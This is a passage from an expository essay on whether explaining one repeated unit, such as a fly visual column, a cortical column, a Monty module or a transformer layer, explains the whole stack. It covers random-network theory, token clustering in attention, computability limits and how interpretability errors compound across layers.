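The tiled model assumes perfect repetition, but its data came from small pieces of tissue and incomplete reconstructions. Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025) later published a complete catalogue of one optic lobe in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*. They sorted about 53,000 neurons into 732 types.

The catalogue supports the assumption for the core of the circuit. Fifteen types of neuron occur once in nearly every column, and most of the columns missing one are at the edge of the eye. When Nern and colleagues grouped these neurons by their connections alone, every neuron was grouped with others of its own type. If the wiring varied much from column to column, some should have ended up in the wrong group.

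Other parts of the lobe are less regular. Many cell types are denser near the eye's equator. A strip along the upper rim has special cells for detecting polarized light, and a small region involved in the daily clock has no obvious map of the visual field. Some neurons are far too large to belong to any column. One of them, CT1, connects to more than 10,000 other cells, and Lappalainen and colleagues had to model it as if it had a separate compartment in each column.

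About 60 types account for three quarters of the neurons, so describing the repeated circuit covers most of the neurons but leaves out most of the types, including many of the 352 that carry signals to the central brain. Understanding the circuit perfectly would explain a lot about how the fly detects motion, but much less about what it does with that information.

### Is there a standard column in the cortex?

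Later descriptions of the cortex are less uniform than Mountcastle's constant count of about 110 neurons per cylinder of tissue. *The fractal brain*, a review of repeating structure in the nervous system, gives 80–100 neurons for the *minicolumn*, the narrowest proposed unit, but reports wide variation in size and composition. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, note that the primary visual cortex (V1) has a much higher neuron density than the rest of the cortex. The count per cylinder also depends on the thickness of the cortex, so density alone doesn't determine it.

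Even if every column had exactly the same number of neurons, that would be weak evidence that columns perform the same function. The layers of a transformer are also all the same size, but they aren't interchangeable.

It is also unclear where a column ends. Haueis and Margulies point out that stained tissue shows no boundaries between the columns that Mountcastle found with electrodes. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that minicolumns are separate because their vertical connections are stronger than the horizontal ones. This is close to Simon's condition for studying parts separately, but it doesn't seem to hold. In one reconstruction of neurons from the visual cortex of a cat, 90% of the synapses were with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away from the minicolumn.

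The fly's columns also depend heavily on their neighbours, but the tiled model worked because those connections are regular, so this problem doesn't necessarily rule out the unit view. The missing boundaries are a stronger objection to studying a cortical column in isolation than to the idea that its wiring repeats.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams went further in a 2005 review for the fiftieth anniversary of Mountcastle's discovery. Haueis quotes their "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Some of their evidence came from comparing species. The clearest case is *ocular dominance columns*, which are patches of V1 whose neurons respond mainly to one eye. Macaques and humans have them. According to *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, Adams and Horton found them in some squirrel monkeys but not in others, and in one animal in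 only part of V1. Yet neurons in a squirrel monkey's V1 appeared capable of supporting depth perception, one suggested purpose of the columns. Tree shrews have no ocular dominance columns, while *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reported in 2025 that mice have something similar to them.

Natural variation is useful here because experiments are difficult. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* explains that mutations that disrupt columns often disrupt other wiring too, so even in flies researchers could not easily test whether the brain needs its columns. The evidence from squirrel monkeys suggests that an animal can see even if its neurons aren't grouped by which eye they respond to. It doesn't show that the local circuit differs between areas, since neurons could follow the same wiring diagram whether or not those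 with similar preferences are grouped together.

### The canonical microcircuit outside visual cortex

The *canonical microcircuit* is a proposed wiring diagram for any patch of cortex, and it doesn't require columns to have edges. In this diagram, excitatory neurons in different layers excite one another, which amplifies the input, while inhibitory neurons limit the activity. A simplified calculation shows how the amplification works. If a group of neurons feeds a fraction w of its activity back to itself, its activity settles at

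activity = input / (1 − w)

The circuit doubles its input when w = 0.5 and multiplies it by five when w = 0.8. Inhibition can reduce this gain, so the same circuit can respond strongly to weak inputs without being overwhelmed by strong ones.

Most of the evidence for the diagram comes from V1 in cats and monkeys. Beul and Hilgetag argue that V1 is a poor standard because it is the most extreme area in the cortex, with the densest neurons and the most distinct layers. *Agranular* areas, which lack the fourth of the usual six layers, are at the other extreme, and most of the cortex lies between the two. Researchers don't agree on a detailed diagram even for cat V1, where the two most comprehensive data sets differ on which layers excite each other.

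Beul and Hilgetag discuss an experiment on mice that compared three areas. The experimenters used light to activate inhibitory neurons and mapped which excitatory neurons they affected. Inhibition within layers was fairly similar in all three areas, but inhibition between layers differed. In V1, the upper, middle and deep layers all inhibited one another. In the primary touch area, the upper and deep layers did not inhibit each other, and in the primary motor area there was no substantial inhibition between any of the layers. Beul and Hilgetag take this as a real difference in wiring, but acknowledge that differences in neuron shape could have distorted the measurements.

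They then used the published evidence on rodents to draw a tentative diagram of agranular frontal cortex. The diagram shows excitatory connections in both directions between the upper and deep layers, loops of excitation and inhibition within layers, and no inhibitory connections between layers. They found no studies that reported whether one kind of inhibitory connection exists.

This diagram differs from detailed diagrams of V1, but it closely resembles the much simpler one that introduced the idea of a canonical microcircuit. So whether an explanation of one area applies to another depends on how detailed it is. Local loops may well amplify weak inputs and control the gain across the cortex, but knowing that isn't enough to work out what any patch amplifies or why. A detailed simulation based on V1 would probably be wrong about motor cortex.

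### The neurons differ as well

Two areas with identical wiring could still behave differently if their neurons had different electrical properties. In *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026) tested this in marmosets, which are small monkeys. They recorded from neurons in slices of V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and attention. They obtained 483 usable recordings from 51 animals and compared 450 from the upper layers.

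| Median | V1 | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| *Excitatory neurons* | | |
| Smallest current that makes the neuron fire (picoamperes) | 25 | 85 |
| Width of the electrical spike at half its height (milliseconds) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| *Fast-spiking inhibitory neurons* | | |
| Smallest current that makes the neuron fire (picoamperes) | 175 | 77.5 |
| Width of the electrical spike at half its height (milliseconds) | 0.27 | 0.34 |

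Excitatory neurons in prefrontal cortex typically need more than three times as much current to fire as those in V1, whereas fast-spiking inhibitory neurons need less than half as much as their V1 counterparts. Both kinds also fire in bursts more often in prefrontal cortex. A third, more varied group of inhibitory neurons differs less between the two areas.

The fly model assumed that every neuron of a given type has the same electrical properties in every column. A model of the marmoset cortex couldn't assume this of all excitatory neurons. It could treat the prefrontal ones as a separate type, but the more areas that needed their own types, the fewer areas an explanation of one area would apply to.

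In prefrontal excitatory neurons, the upper branches of the input fibres were about 2.6 times as long in total as in V1, and excitatory neurons of similar size had similar electrical resistance in both areas. A defender of uniformity could argue that the prefrontal excitatory neurons are mostly larger versions of the ones in V1, but that wouldn't explain why the inhibitory neurons differed in the opposite direction.

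The two areas are also at opposite ends of the visual pathway, so most pairs of areas probably differ less. Feyerabend and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only subtle differences between prefrontal cortex and another high-level area in macaques. The shapes of excitatory neurons differ much less between V1 and frontal cortex in mice than in macaques. Mouse cortex may be more uniform than monkey cortex, which matters because much of the evidence on detailed wiring comes from mice.

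### One wiring rule in several visual areas

The best recent evidence for uniformity comes from MICrONS, a project that mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, including parts of V1 and three higher visual areas. Researchers recorded the activity of an estimated 76,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the data to test whether neurons that respond alike are more likely to connect.

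They selected 148 neurons whose outgoing fibres people had checked by hand and compared three groups of other neurons with each of them.

- *Partners* receive at least one synapse from the neuron.
- *Near misses* have a branch within 5 thousandths of a millimetre of the neuron's outgoing fibre but receive no synapse.
- *Other neurons in the area* never come that close.

Ding and colleagues trained a network to predict how each recorded neuron would respond to new videos, then used it to calculate how similarly pairs of neurons would respond to 250 ten-second clips. Partners responded most like the original neuron, followed by near misses and then other neurons in the area. So fibres tend to grow towards neurons with similar responses and to connect to the most similar of those they pass. This *like-to-like* rule held within V1, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions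 between them.

The rule that similar neurons connect depends on the kind of similarity. Two neurons can respond to the same kind of pattern or to the same part of the visual field. Both similarities predicted where fibres grew, but only the similarity in pattern predicted which nearby neurons received a synapse. In three of the four kinds of connection that Ding and colleagues examined, the targets of a single neuron also resembled one another more than the rule for pairs would predict.

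If the rule holds across the cortex, it would carry over as a description, but it is only a statistical tendency. The correlation between the similarity of two connected neurons and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The fly model gives the number of synapses between two neurons from their types and positions, whereas the mouse rule only makes a connection somewhat more or less likely, which is far too little to reconstruct a circuit.

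The tendency of neurons to connect like to like also doesn't determine what an area computes, since it could occur both in an area that detects edges and in one that detects faces. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images and found that it developed the same tendency, although it has no cortical layers or columns. Removing its like-to-like connections harmed its performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. Such connections therefore seem useful, but they can arise from learning in very different systems. Finding them in two areas suggests that the areas learn in similar ways, which is the weaker form of the unit view, but the areas could still have different circuits.

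The data come from one mouse, and only from excitatory neurons in neighbouring visual areas. The strength of the rule also varied between layers and areas. Looking for the rule in motor or frontal cortex would be a more demanding test, because the layers there are different, and the inhibitory connections between them probably are too.

### Monty, a machine made of voting modules

Monty, the system based on Hawkins's theory of columns, shows what modules can do when engineers deliberately make them alike. Each *learning module* acts as a column, receives input from one small sensor patch, and recognizes an object in several steps. Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, such as mugs, forks and boxes.

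1. The patch reports the location of one point on the surface, the orientation of the surface there, and a few other features such as colour.
2. The module compares this with its stored objects, which are sets of points in three-dimensional coordinates. It lists many hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation and a location on the object.
3. The sensor moves, and the module shifts the location in every hypothesis by the same movement, adjusted for the rotation.
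4. The evidence for a hypothesis rises if the new observation matches what the stored object has at that location, and falls if the orientation of the surface doesn't match.
5. The module stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

During training, Monty sensed each object in 14 rotations and received its correct name and rotation. When tested on these rotations, it identified 98.6% of objects correctly. Accuracy was 95.1% with noisy sensors, 93.0% with random new rotations, and 88.1% with both. Accuracy was still 73.1% when every surface also appeared the same bright blue, so Monty relies mainly on shape.

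Monty also learned from very few examples. After seeing each object from one side, it recognized about 50% of them in new rotations, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same views. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was worse at judging their rotation. When the objects came one at a time, Monty kept nearly all it had learned because it stores each object separately, whereas the transformer forgot earlier objects. The drawback of separate storage is that the computation needed to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects stored.

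These results mainly show what one module can do with built-in knowledge of three-dimensional geometry. Copies of the module interact by voting. If one module's leading hypothesis is that its patch is on the rim of a mug, the displacement to a second module's patch implies where on the mug that patch should be, perhaps on the handle. The second module then raises the evidence for its own hypotheses that agree. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to recognize an object, with about the same accuracy.

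Some of this gain in speed would occur without voting. Monty stopped as soon as two modules had reached a conclusion, however many it had, and two out of eight will usually finish sooner than two out of two. For example, if modules worked independently and finished at random times between 0 and 100 steps, the second to finish would do so at about step 67 on average with two modules, and at about step 22 with eight. The comparison varied the number of modules, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from voting.

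The tasks were also narrow. Monty sensed one rigid object at a time, in simulation. Leadholm and colleagues did not test objects that move by themselves, objects composed of other objects, or learning without labels. Hawkins's theory, by contrast, is supposed to cover language and mathematics as well as physical objects.

Monty's success supports the biological claim only slightly. It shows that a module with a view as narrow as a column's can learn whole objects, which answers the objection that a column never could. It also shows that a single module can work without the others, as the unit view requires. But engineers can repeat modules in many ways. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) requires only that a system inspired by minicolumns have one neural module that repeats within a closed system, and designs with little else in common fit that description. Even Monty's voting doesn't depend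 on one kind of module. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) proposes to change what happens inside the modules and keep the voting unchanged.

Leadholm and colleagues say they did not aim for biological realism in the implementation. Monty's modules contain coordinates and evidence scores instead of neurons, so physiologists can't compare them with recordings cell by cell, as they could with the fly model. Physiologists could still test Hawkins's theory by recording from a column in the touch area that receives input from one fingertip. If he is right, some of its neurons should respond according to where the finger is on a familiar object, even when two places on the object feel the same.

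## When one block is enough to predict the stack

For some stacks, a formula for one layer is enough to calculate what any number of layers will do. The best-understood example is a network before training, when its weights are still random.

### Two inputs in a random network

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues studied plain networks with no attention or residual stream. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of independent random weights and applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result. The researchers asked how similar two inputs remain after several layers. One measure of similarity is c, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

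In a very wide layer, the similarity of the outputs depends only on the similarity of the inputs. Each neuron computes a random weighted sum of each input, and across the layer these pairs of sums have correlation c. With thousands of neurons, chance deviations nearly cancel. Suppose the nonlinear function is ReLU and the weights have the right size to keep the average strength of the activity constant from layer to layer. The new similarity is then

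c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) gives the formula in this form and traces it to Cho and Saul (2009).

For two perpendicular inputs, c = 0 and the formula gives 1/π, or about 0.318. The outputs are partly alike because ReLU never produces a negative number, so they all point into the same corner of the space. Putting 0.318 back into the formula gives 0.494 for the second layer, and repeating this gives 0.605 for the third and about 0.87 for the tenth. After 100 layers, every pair of inputs has a similarity of at least 0.996, even if they started in opposite directions.

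If the formula's slope at c = 1 is below 1, two nearly identical inputs become more alike at every layer, and if it is above 1, they separate. Poole and colleagues call these regimes order and chaos. In networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the sizes of the random weights and biases determine the regime. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer matched the predictions closely. The ReLU formula has a slope of exactly 1 there, which is why its similarities approach 1 so slowly.

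Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the slope to predict which networks engineers can train. If the slope χ is below 1, the remaining gap between c and 1 shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, where

ξ = −1 / ln χ

A slope of 0.9 gives ξ ≈ 9.5 layers. A network much deeper than that produces almost the same output for every input, which leaves little information for training to use in telling inputs apart. The researchers trained networks of many depths on images of digits and everyday objects, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. The statistics of one layer therefore predicted roughly how deep a network could be and still train. An engineer can also use them to choose the initial weights.

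Real layers have a limited width, so the chance deviations never cancel completely. Jakub and Nica calculated this effect for ReLU networks in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023). With infinitely wide layers, the angle between two inputs after l layers is about 3π/l. In layers of n neurons, the deviations shrink the angle by a further factor of about 1 − 1/n per layer, and this extra shrinkage dominates once the depth exceeds the width. Their corrected formula fitted 5,000 simulated networks with 256 neurons per layer well, while the infinite-width formula underestimated how fast the angle shrinks. Under the infinite-width formula, all random networks would also behave identically, but the simulated networks varied more as depth increased.

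Training is a more serious problem for the theory, because the calculation assumes that a layer's weights are independent of the activity it receives. During training, each correction to layer 5 depends on what layer 4 passes to it and on what the later layers do with the result. The weights of different layers become dependent on one another, as those of an induction head and its previous-token head do. The similarity of two inputs to a layer is then no longer enough to predict the similarity of its outputs. Suppose two cat photos have the same similarity c as a cat photo and a dog photo. Random layers treat both pairs alike, but a trained classifier should bring the two cats together and move the dog away, so no formula that contains only c can describe what happens to both pairs.

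### Attention with the same weights at every layer

Other results assume that every layer has identical weights. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles and depth as time, so each layer moves every token a little. Its model has one attention head and no MLPs or normalization. The paper proves that the tokens, suitably rescaled, gather around a few places. If the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, for instance, these places are usually the corners of a flat-sided shape with far fewer corners than there are tokens.

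The same researchers added a form of normalization in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). It keeps every token on a sphere of radius 1. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices all leave vectors unchanged, and token i moves according to

dx(i)/dt = the part of Σ a(i, j) x(j) that is perpendicular to x(i)

The attention weights a(i, j) are proportional to exp(β x(i)·x(j)) and sum to 1 over j. The larger β is, the more a token attends to tokens like itself. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, so the tokens attract one another. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point.

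A language model whose tokens all ended at one fixed point would make the same prediction for every prompt. But reaching that point may take far more layers than any real model has. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that for large β the tokens first form several clusters, which can remain separate for a time that grows exponentially with β before they merge.

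Rigollet also describes a case that reduces to one number, as the ReLU network does. If all pairs among n tokens start with the same similarity ρ, they continue to share one value, and it changes according to

dρ/dt = 2(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (n − 1 + e^(β(1 − ρ)))

Close to ρ = 1, the remaining gap shrinks as e^(−2t) in models that normalize the tokens after attention. In models that normalize before attention, such as GPT and Llama, the gap shrinks only as 1/t², so the tokens still merge in theory, but much later.

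For very long texts, a single layer can indicate what the stack will do. Suppose β = γ ln n, where n is the number of tokens, and every pair of tokens starts with similarity 0.5. As n increases, the outputs of one attention layer become identical if γ is below 2 and keep their similarity of 0.5 if γ is above 2. At exactly 2, their similarity approaches 0.8. Several models designed for long texts scale attention with the logarithm of the length.

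Geshkovski and colleagues found some evidence of clustering in ALBERT, a trained language model that uses the same weights in every layer. They ran it on a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the similarities between tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and further when they ran it for 48. One paragraph is limited evidence, and the theorem doesn't fully explain the result because ALBERT also has MLPs. Clustering also differs from the fixed points of trained looped models, where each token stops changing but the tokens need not become alike.

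Later papers relax the assumptions one at a time. When tokens can't attend to later ones, as in most language models, the first token attends only to itself, and the value matrix gradually turns it towards the direction the matrix stretches most. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) discusses a conjecture, supported by simulations, that all later tokens end up in this direction or the opposite one. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves the conjecture for value matrices that stretch every direction by a different positive amount.

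Yi's counterexample needs only two tokens in a plane. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the first token settles at (1, 0). Suppose the second token is at (−0.8, 0.6) and gives a third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. Its update is

⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is exactly twice the token's own position, so normalization cancels the doubling and the token stays where it is. Yi found query and key weights that produce these proportions, and proved that with these weights, nearby starting points converge to this arrangement. In a simulation with 20,000 random starts, 38% ended with the second token in such a position. We therefore can't predict where the tokens go from the value matrix alone, even in a block with only a few weights.

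Clustering can also occur when the layers have different weights. In *Homogenized Transformers* (2026), Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet drew new random attention weights for every layer and head, and showed that tokens can still cluster. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), Fedorov, Sander and colleagues made only the value matrices random. They proved that two tokens in d dimensions sometimes end at opposite points of the sphere if cosh(2β) is greater than d − 2, and always merge otherwise. For d = 4, tokens can end at opposite points only if β is above about 0.66. Like the ReLU recursion, these results describe a network before training, and both groups acknowledge that training correlates the weights of different layers.

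All these models leave out MLPs. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) proved that an MLP can bring almost any set of tokens as close as desired to any chosen point, whatever the attention weights are. The MLP has to push harder than the value matrix can, and for some attention weights a weaker MLP will always fail. The proof uses an MLP built for the purpose, but measurements of deployed models showed that the MLPs in some layers exceeded this strength for part of their possible inputs, while those in later layers stayed below it. A theory of attention alone therefore can't predict where the tokens of a real transformer end up.

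### Known rules that are hard to predict

Someone can know a repeated rule exactly and still have trouble predicting its results. The standard example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in the 1970s as a model of an animal population:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the size of the population as a fraction of the largest possible, and r determines how fast it grows.

| r | What x does in the long run |
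|---|---|
| 2.8 | settles at 0.643 |
| 3.2 | alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 |
| 3.5 | cycles through four values |
| 4 | never settles or repeats, for almost every start |

For r above 1, the map has a steady state at 1 − 1/r, where its slope is 2 − r. The steady state attracts nearby values if this slope is between −1 and 1, which requires r below 3. Poole and colleagues use the same kind of test to separate order from chaos. At r = 4, a small difference between two starting values doubles on average with each step, so a difference of one millionth becomes large after about 20 steps. The long-run statistics are still predictable: for almost every start, x is above 0.9 on about 20% of the steps. Finding that figure requires the idea of a long-run distribution, which does not appear in the rule, so Anderson's argument that large systems need concepts of their own applies even to this simple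 map.

Knowing a transformer's code is like knowing this formula without knowing r. A looped model runs for a limited number of loops, so how fast differences grow or shrink matters more than its long-run behaviour. Over 32 loops, a factor of 0.9 per loop shrinks a difference to about 3% of its original size, while a factor of 2, if nothing else limits the growth, multiplies it by more than 4 billion.

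Rule 110 is harder to predict in a stronger sense. It acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and updates them all at once. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Matthew Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) that this rule can carry out any computation. He arranged small patterns that travel along the row and change one another when they collide, so that the collisions perform the steps of a program.

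Some questions about Rule 110, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear, are therefore *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case. A procedure that could always answer the pattern question could also be used to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. These questions are undecidable even though we know the unit completely, since its rule has only eight cases.

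Cook's proof needs an infinite row and unlimited time. A ring of 100 cells has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible states, so it must eventually repeat, and running it could in principle answer any question about its future. A network with a fixed number of layers is easier still because it stops after a known number of steps, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. But there may be no quicker way to find its output than to run it. Neary and Woods (2006) proved that predicting a cell of Rule 110 after a given number of steps is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists expect that such problems have no drastic shortcut, even with many processors working in parallel.

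### Checking any number of copies

Software engineers also work with identical units, such as copies of one program running on many computers. They want to be sure that two copies never change the same record at once, however many copies there are, but testing 2, 3 or 50 copies doesn't establish this for 51.

In *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986), Apt and Kozen proved that no procedure can settle such questions for every family of systems. Suzuki showed in 1988 that this is true even for identical copies connected in a ring. The basic idea is that each copy acts as one memory cell, so n copies can simulate a computer with n cells. The property "no copy ever signals that the program has stopped" then holds for every number of copies exactly when the program never stops, so a general checking procedure would again contradict Turing's result. For any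 fixed number of copies, a computer could check the property by going through all the states.

With extra conditions, checking a few copies can be enough. *Reasoning about Rings* (Emerson and Namjoshi, 1995) considers copies that pass a token around a ring in one direction. The token here is a permission to act, not a token of text, and it carries no other information. The paper proves that for many properties a small ring, called a *cutoff*, behaves like a ring of any size. A ring of two copies is enough for properties of one copy at a time, and a ring of four is enough for properties of any two copies, such as never acting at the same moment. The result excludes properties that count steps, since the token takes longer to travel around a larger ring.

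Cutoffs work here because the copies exchange so little information. The only information a copy gets from the rest of the ring is that the token has come back, whether it passed through three other copies or three hundred. If the copies can exchange even simple messages, the question can become undecidable again, as in Suzuki's rings. Transformer layers pass thousands of numbers to one another at every position in the input, and their weights usually differ, so these cutoff theorems don't apply to them.

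Every property of a particular fixed-size network's outputs is decidable in principle, because the network has a finite number of possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them all. The results on families of systems are more relevant to a looped model that people may run for any number of loops. Tests at 8 and 16 loops don't establish what happens at 48. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with rearrangements, for instance, extra loops helped at first and then did harm. Extending a finding to more loops requires a further argument, such as a proof that the state has settled.

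### How many layers a task needs

Mathematicians can also prove that some tasks require more than one layer, whatever the weights are. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky did this for induction in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), using a result about messages. Suppose Alice knows k random bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message and Bob can't reply, her message has to be about k bits long.

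Suppose they write a text together. Alice puts her bits in every second position. Bob puts zeros between them, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants. The text ends with another question mark, so a model that performs induction will output the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, the final position's query depends only on the final question mark, and every key and value depends on a single token and its position. Alice can therefore add up what her own tokens contribute without knowing where Bob put his question mark. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted sum of her tokens' values and the sum of their weights. Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens and calculates the model's answer. If the model always gets it right, Alice's message must have contained about k bits. For a text of n tokens, this means that

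heads × (numbers per head + 1) × bits per number ≥ about n/2

A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed count of numbers per head. Only the precision of its numbers has to grow slightly as the text gets longer.

The theorem holds no matter how the model learned its weights or how powerful the MLP after the attention part is. The size it requires grows with the length of the text but is modest by current standards. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can transmit about 66,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction by such a layer on texts shorter than about 132,000 tokens.

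Longer chains require more layers, but surprisingly few. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the same three researchers repeat the induction step k times, each time starting from the token that the previous step led to. Following one of these links per layer would take about k layers, but they constructed a transformer that needs only

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 5 layers for 8 links and 11 layers for 1,000. Their transformer has one head per layer, and its width does not grow with k.

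It saves layers by following links from every position at once.

1. The first two layers find, for each position, where its link leads.
2. In the next layer, a position that leads to B attends to B and reads where B leads. Every position now knows where two links lead.
3. Each further layer does the same with the longer jumps, so the distance doubles to four links, then eight, and so on.

The researchers also argue that far fewer layers would not be enough, but their argument depends on an unproved conjecture. The conjecture is that when many computers with limited memory exchange messages in rounds, the number of rounds they need to tell one long cycle from two cycles of half the length grows with the logarithm of the length. If this is true, following k links takes a number of layers at least proportional to log k, provided that k grows as a fixed power of the text's length, no faster than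 its square root. The width multiplied by the number of heads must also grow more slowly than k, so the limit might not apply to a wide enough layer.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved related results for two tasks: keeping track of a system that moves between a fixed number of states, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer can do either task on inputs of length n by repeating one block, with the same weights, if its depth grows as log n. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either task for inputs of every length. These results assume an idealized form of attention and numbers whose precision grows with log n. In experiments on state tracking, the depth that trained transformers needed grew roughly as log n.

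These constructions support the unit view, since one block and a formula for the number of repetitions describe the whole computation. But they only show that suitable weights exist. Most of the looped models trained on walks and rearrangements advanced by a fairly steady number of steps per loop, whereas a model that used doubling would cover one, two, four and then eight steps. The theorems indicate how few loops could be enough, but the number a trained block needs depends on the method it has learned.

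## Whether explanations of single layers add up

Good explanations of every layer in a trained 32-layer model could still combine into a poor explanation of the whole model. Each explanation will be slightly wrong, and each layer also receives the errors from the layers below and may enlarge them.

### How errors combine

Imagine replacing every layer with a simplified version that computes only what its explanation describes. Suppose each simplified layer adds an error of size at most e, and a difference in a layer's input becomes at most g times as large in its output. If the error entering a layer is E, the error leaving it is at most gE + e. Starting from zero, the error is at most e after one layer and e + ge after two. After n layers it is at most

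e(1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = e(g^n − 1)/(g − 1)

When g is exactly 1, the sum is simply ne.

| g | Largest error after 32 layers | Largest error after 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.7e | 10e |
| 1 | 32e | 64e |
| 1.1 | 201e | 4,448e |

If each explanation is off by 1% of the size of the residual stream, the total error could be about 10% of the stream's size when g = 0.9, but twice its size when g = 1.1. In the second case, the combined explanation might be useless.

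*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this bound in which e and g differ from layer to layer. For five of the 22 layers of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, the smallest value of g that Andric could guarantee was between 160,000 and 600,000. The resulting bound is many orders of magnitude larger than the largest error in Andric's experiment. The experiment didn't test any explanations, because the substitute layers were copies of the originals that differed only through numerical rounding.

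Another of Andric's experiments gives a more realistic idea of g. Cutting one MLP's output to a third changed its layer's output by at most 4.26 and the model's final state by at most 42.23, so the change grew about tenfold over the six remaining layers, or roughly 1.5 times per layer. A guaranteed limit of 160,000 per layer would allow it to grow by a factor of more than 10^31 over those six layers.

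The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case, in which every layer stretches the error as much as it can and each new error points in the same direction as the old ones. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their squares add instead of their sizes. After 32 layers with g = 1, the total error is then about 5.7e instead of 32e. With g = 1.1, it is about 46e instead of 201e, even if every layer stretches the errors by the full amount. Some of the remaining error also may not affect the final readout.

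In practice, the total error can exceed the bound if researchers measure e in the usual way, on the original model's activity. The bound requires e to cover every input that a simplified layer might receive. When the layers below are simplified too, the layer's inputs differ from those used to measure e, and its own error may grow.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, discuss the same problem for explanations that are either right or wrong on each input. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps, and each is right on 95% of inputs. If all the steps fail on the same inputs, the whole explanation is right on 95% of them. If the failures are independent, it is right on 36%. If the steps all fail on different inputs, it may never be right, so testing each step alone can't guarantee that the whole explanation is ever right. Palumbo and colleagues therefore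 require a second test, in which each step receives the previous step's output. They note that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) tested the steps only one at a time.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming that reconstructing each component's mechanism necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstructions are exact, since the bound is zero when e = 0, whatever the value of g. Researchers can currently produce only approximate reconstructions.

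### Replacing many layers at once

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and left the attention layers as they were. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the two would agree more often on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The first layer had no MLP, so there were 17 to replace. If each replacement independently had a 96% chance of preserving the top prediction, all 17 together would preserve it about 50% of the time, so the 50% match rate is compatible with good approximations of the individual layers.

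In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues drew for single prompts, the output matches the original model's exactly, but only because they added corrections that make it match. Draye and colleagues report a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score measures how much of the influence in a diagram passes through features instead of these corrections, not how often the outputs match.

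In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs with transcoders in a four-layer model with 67 million weights and measured how much the model's loss rose. A rise of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the right token half as much probability as before. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13–0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56–0.99. Four times the single-layer figures would be 0.52–0.76, so replacing all four raised the loss somewhat more than the single-layer rises added together.

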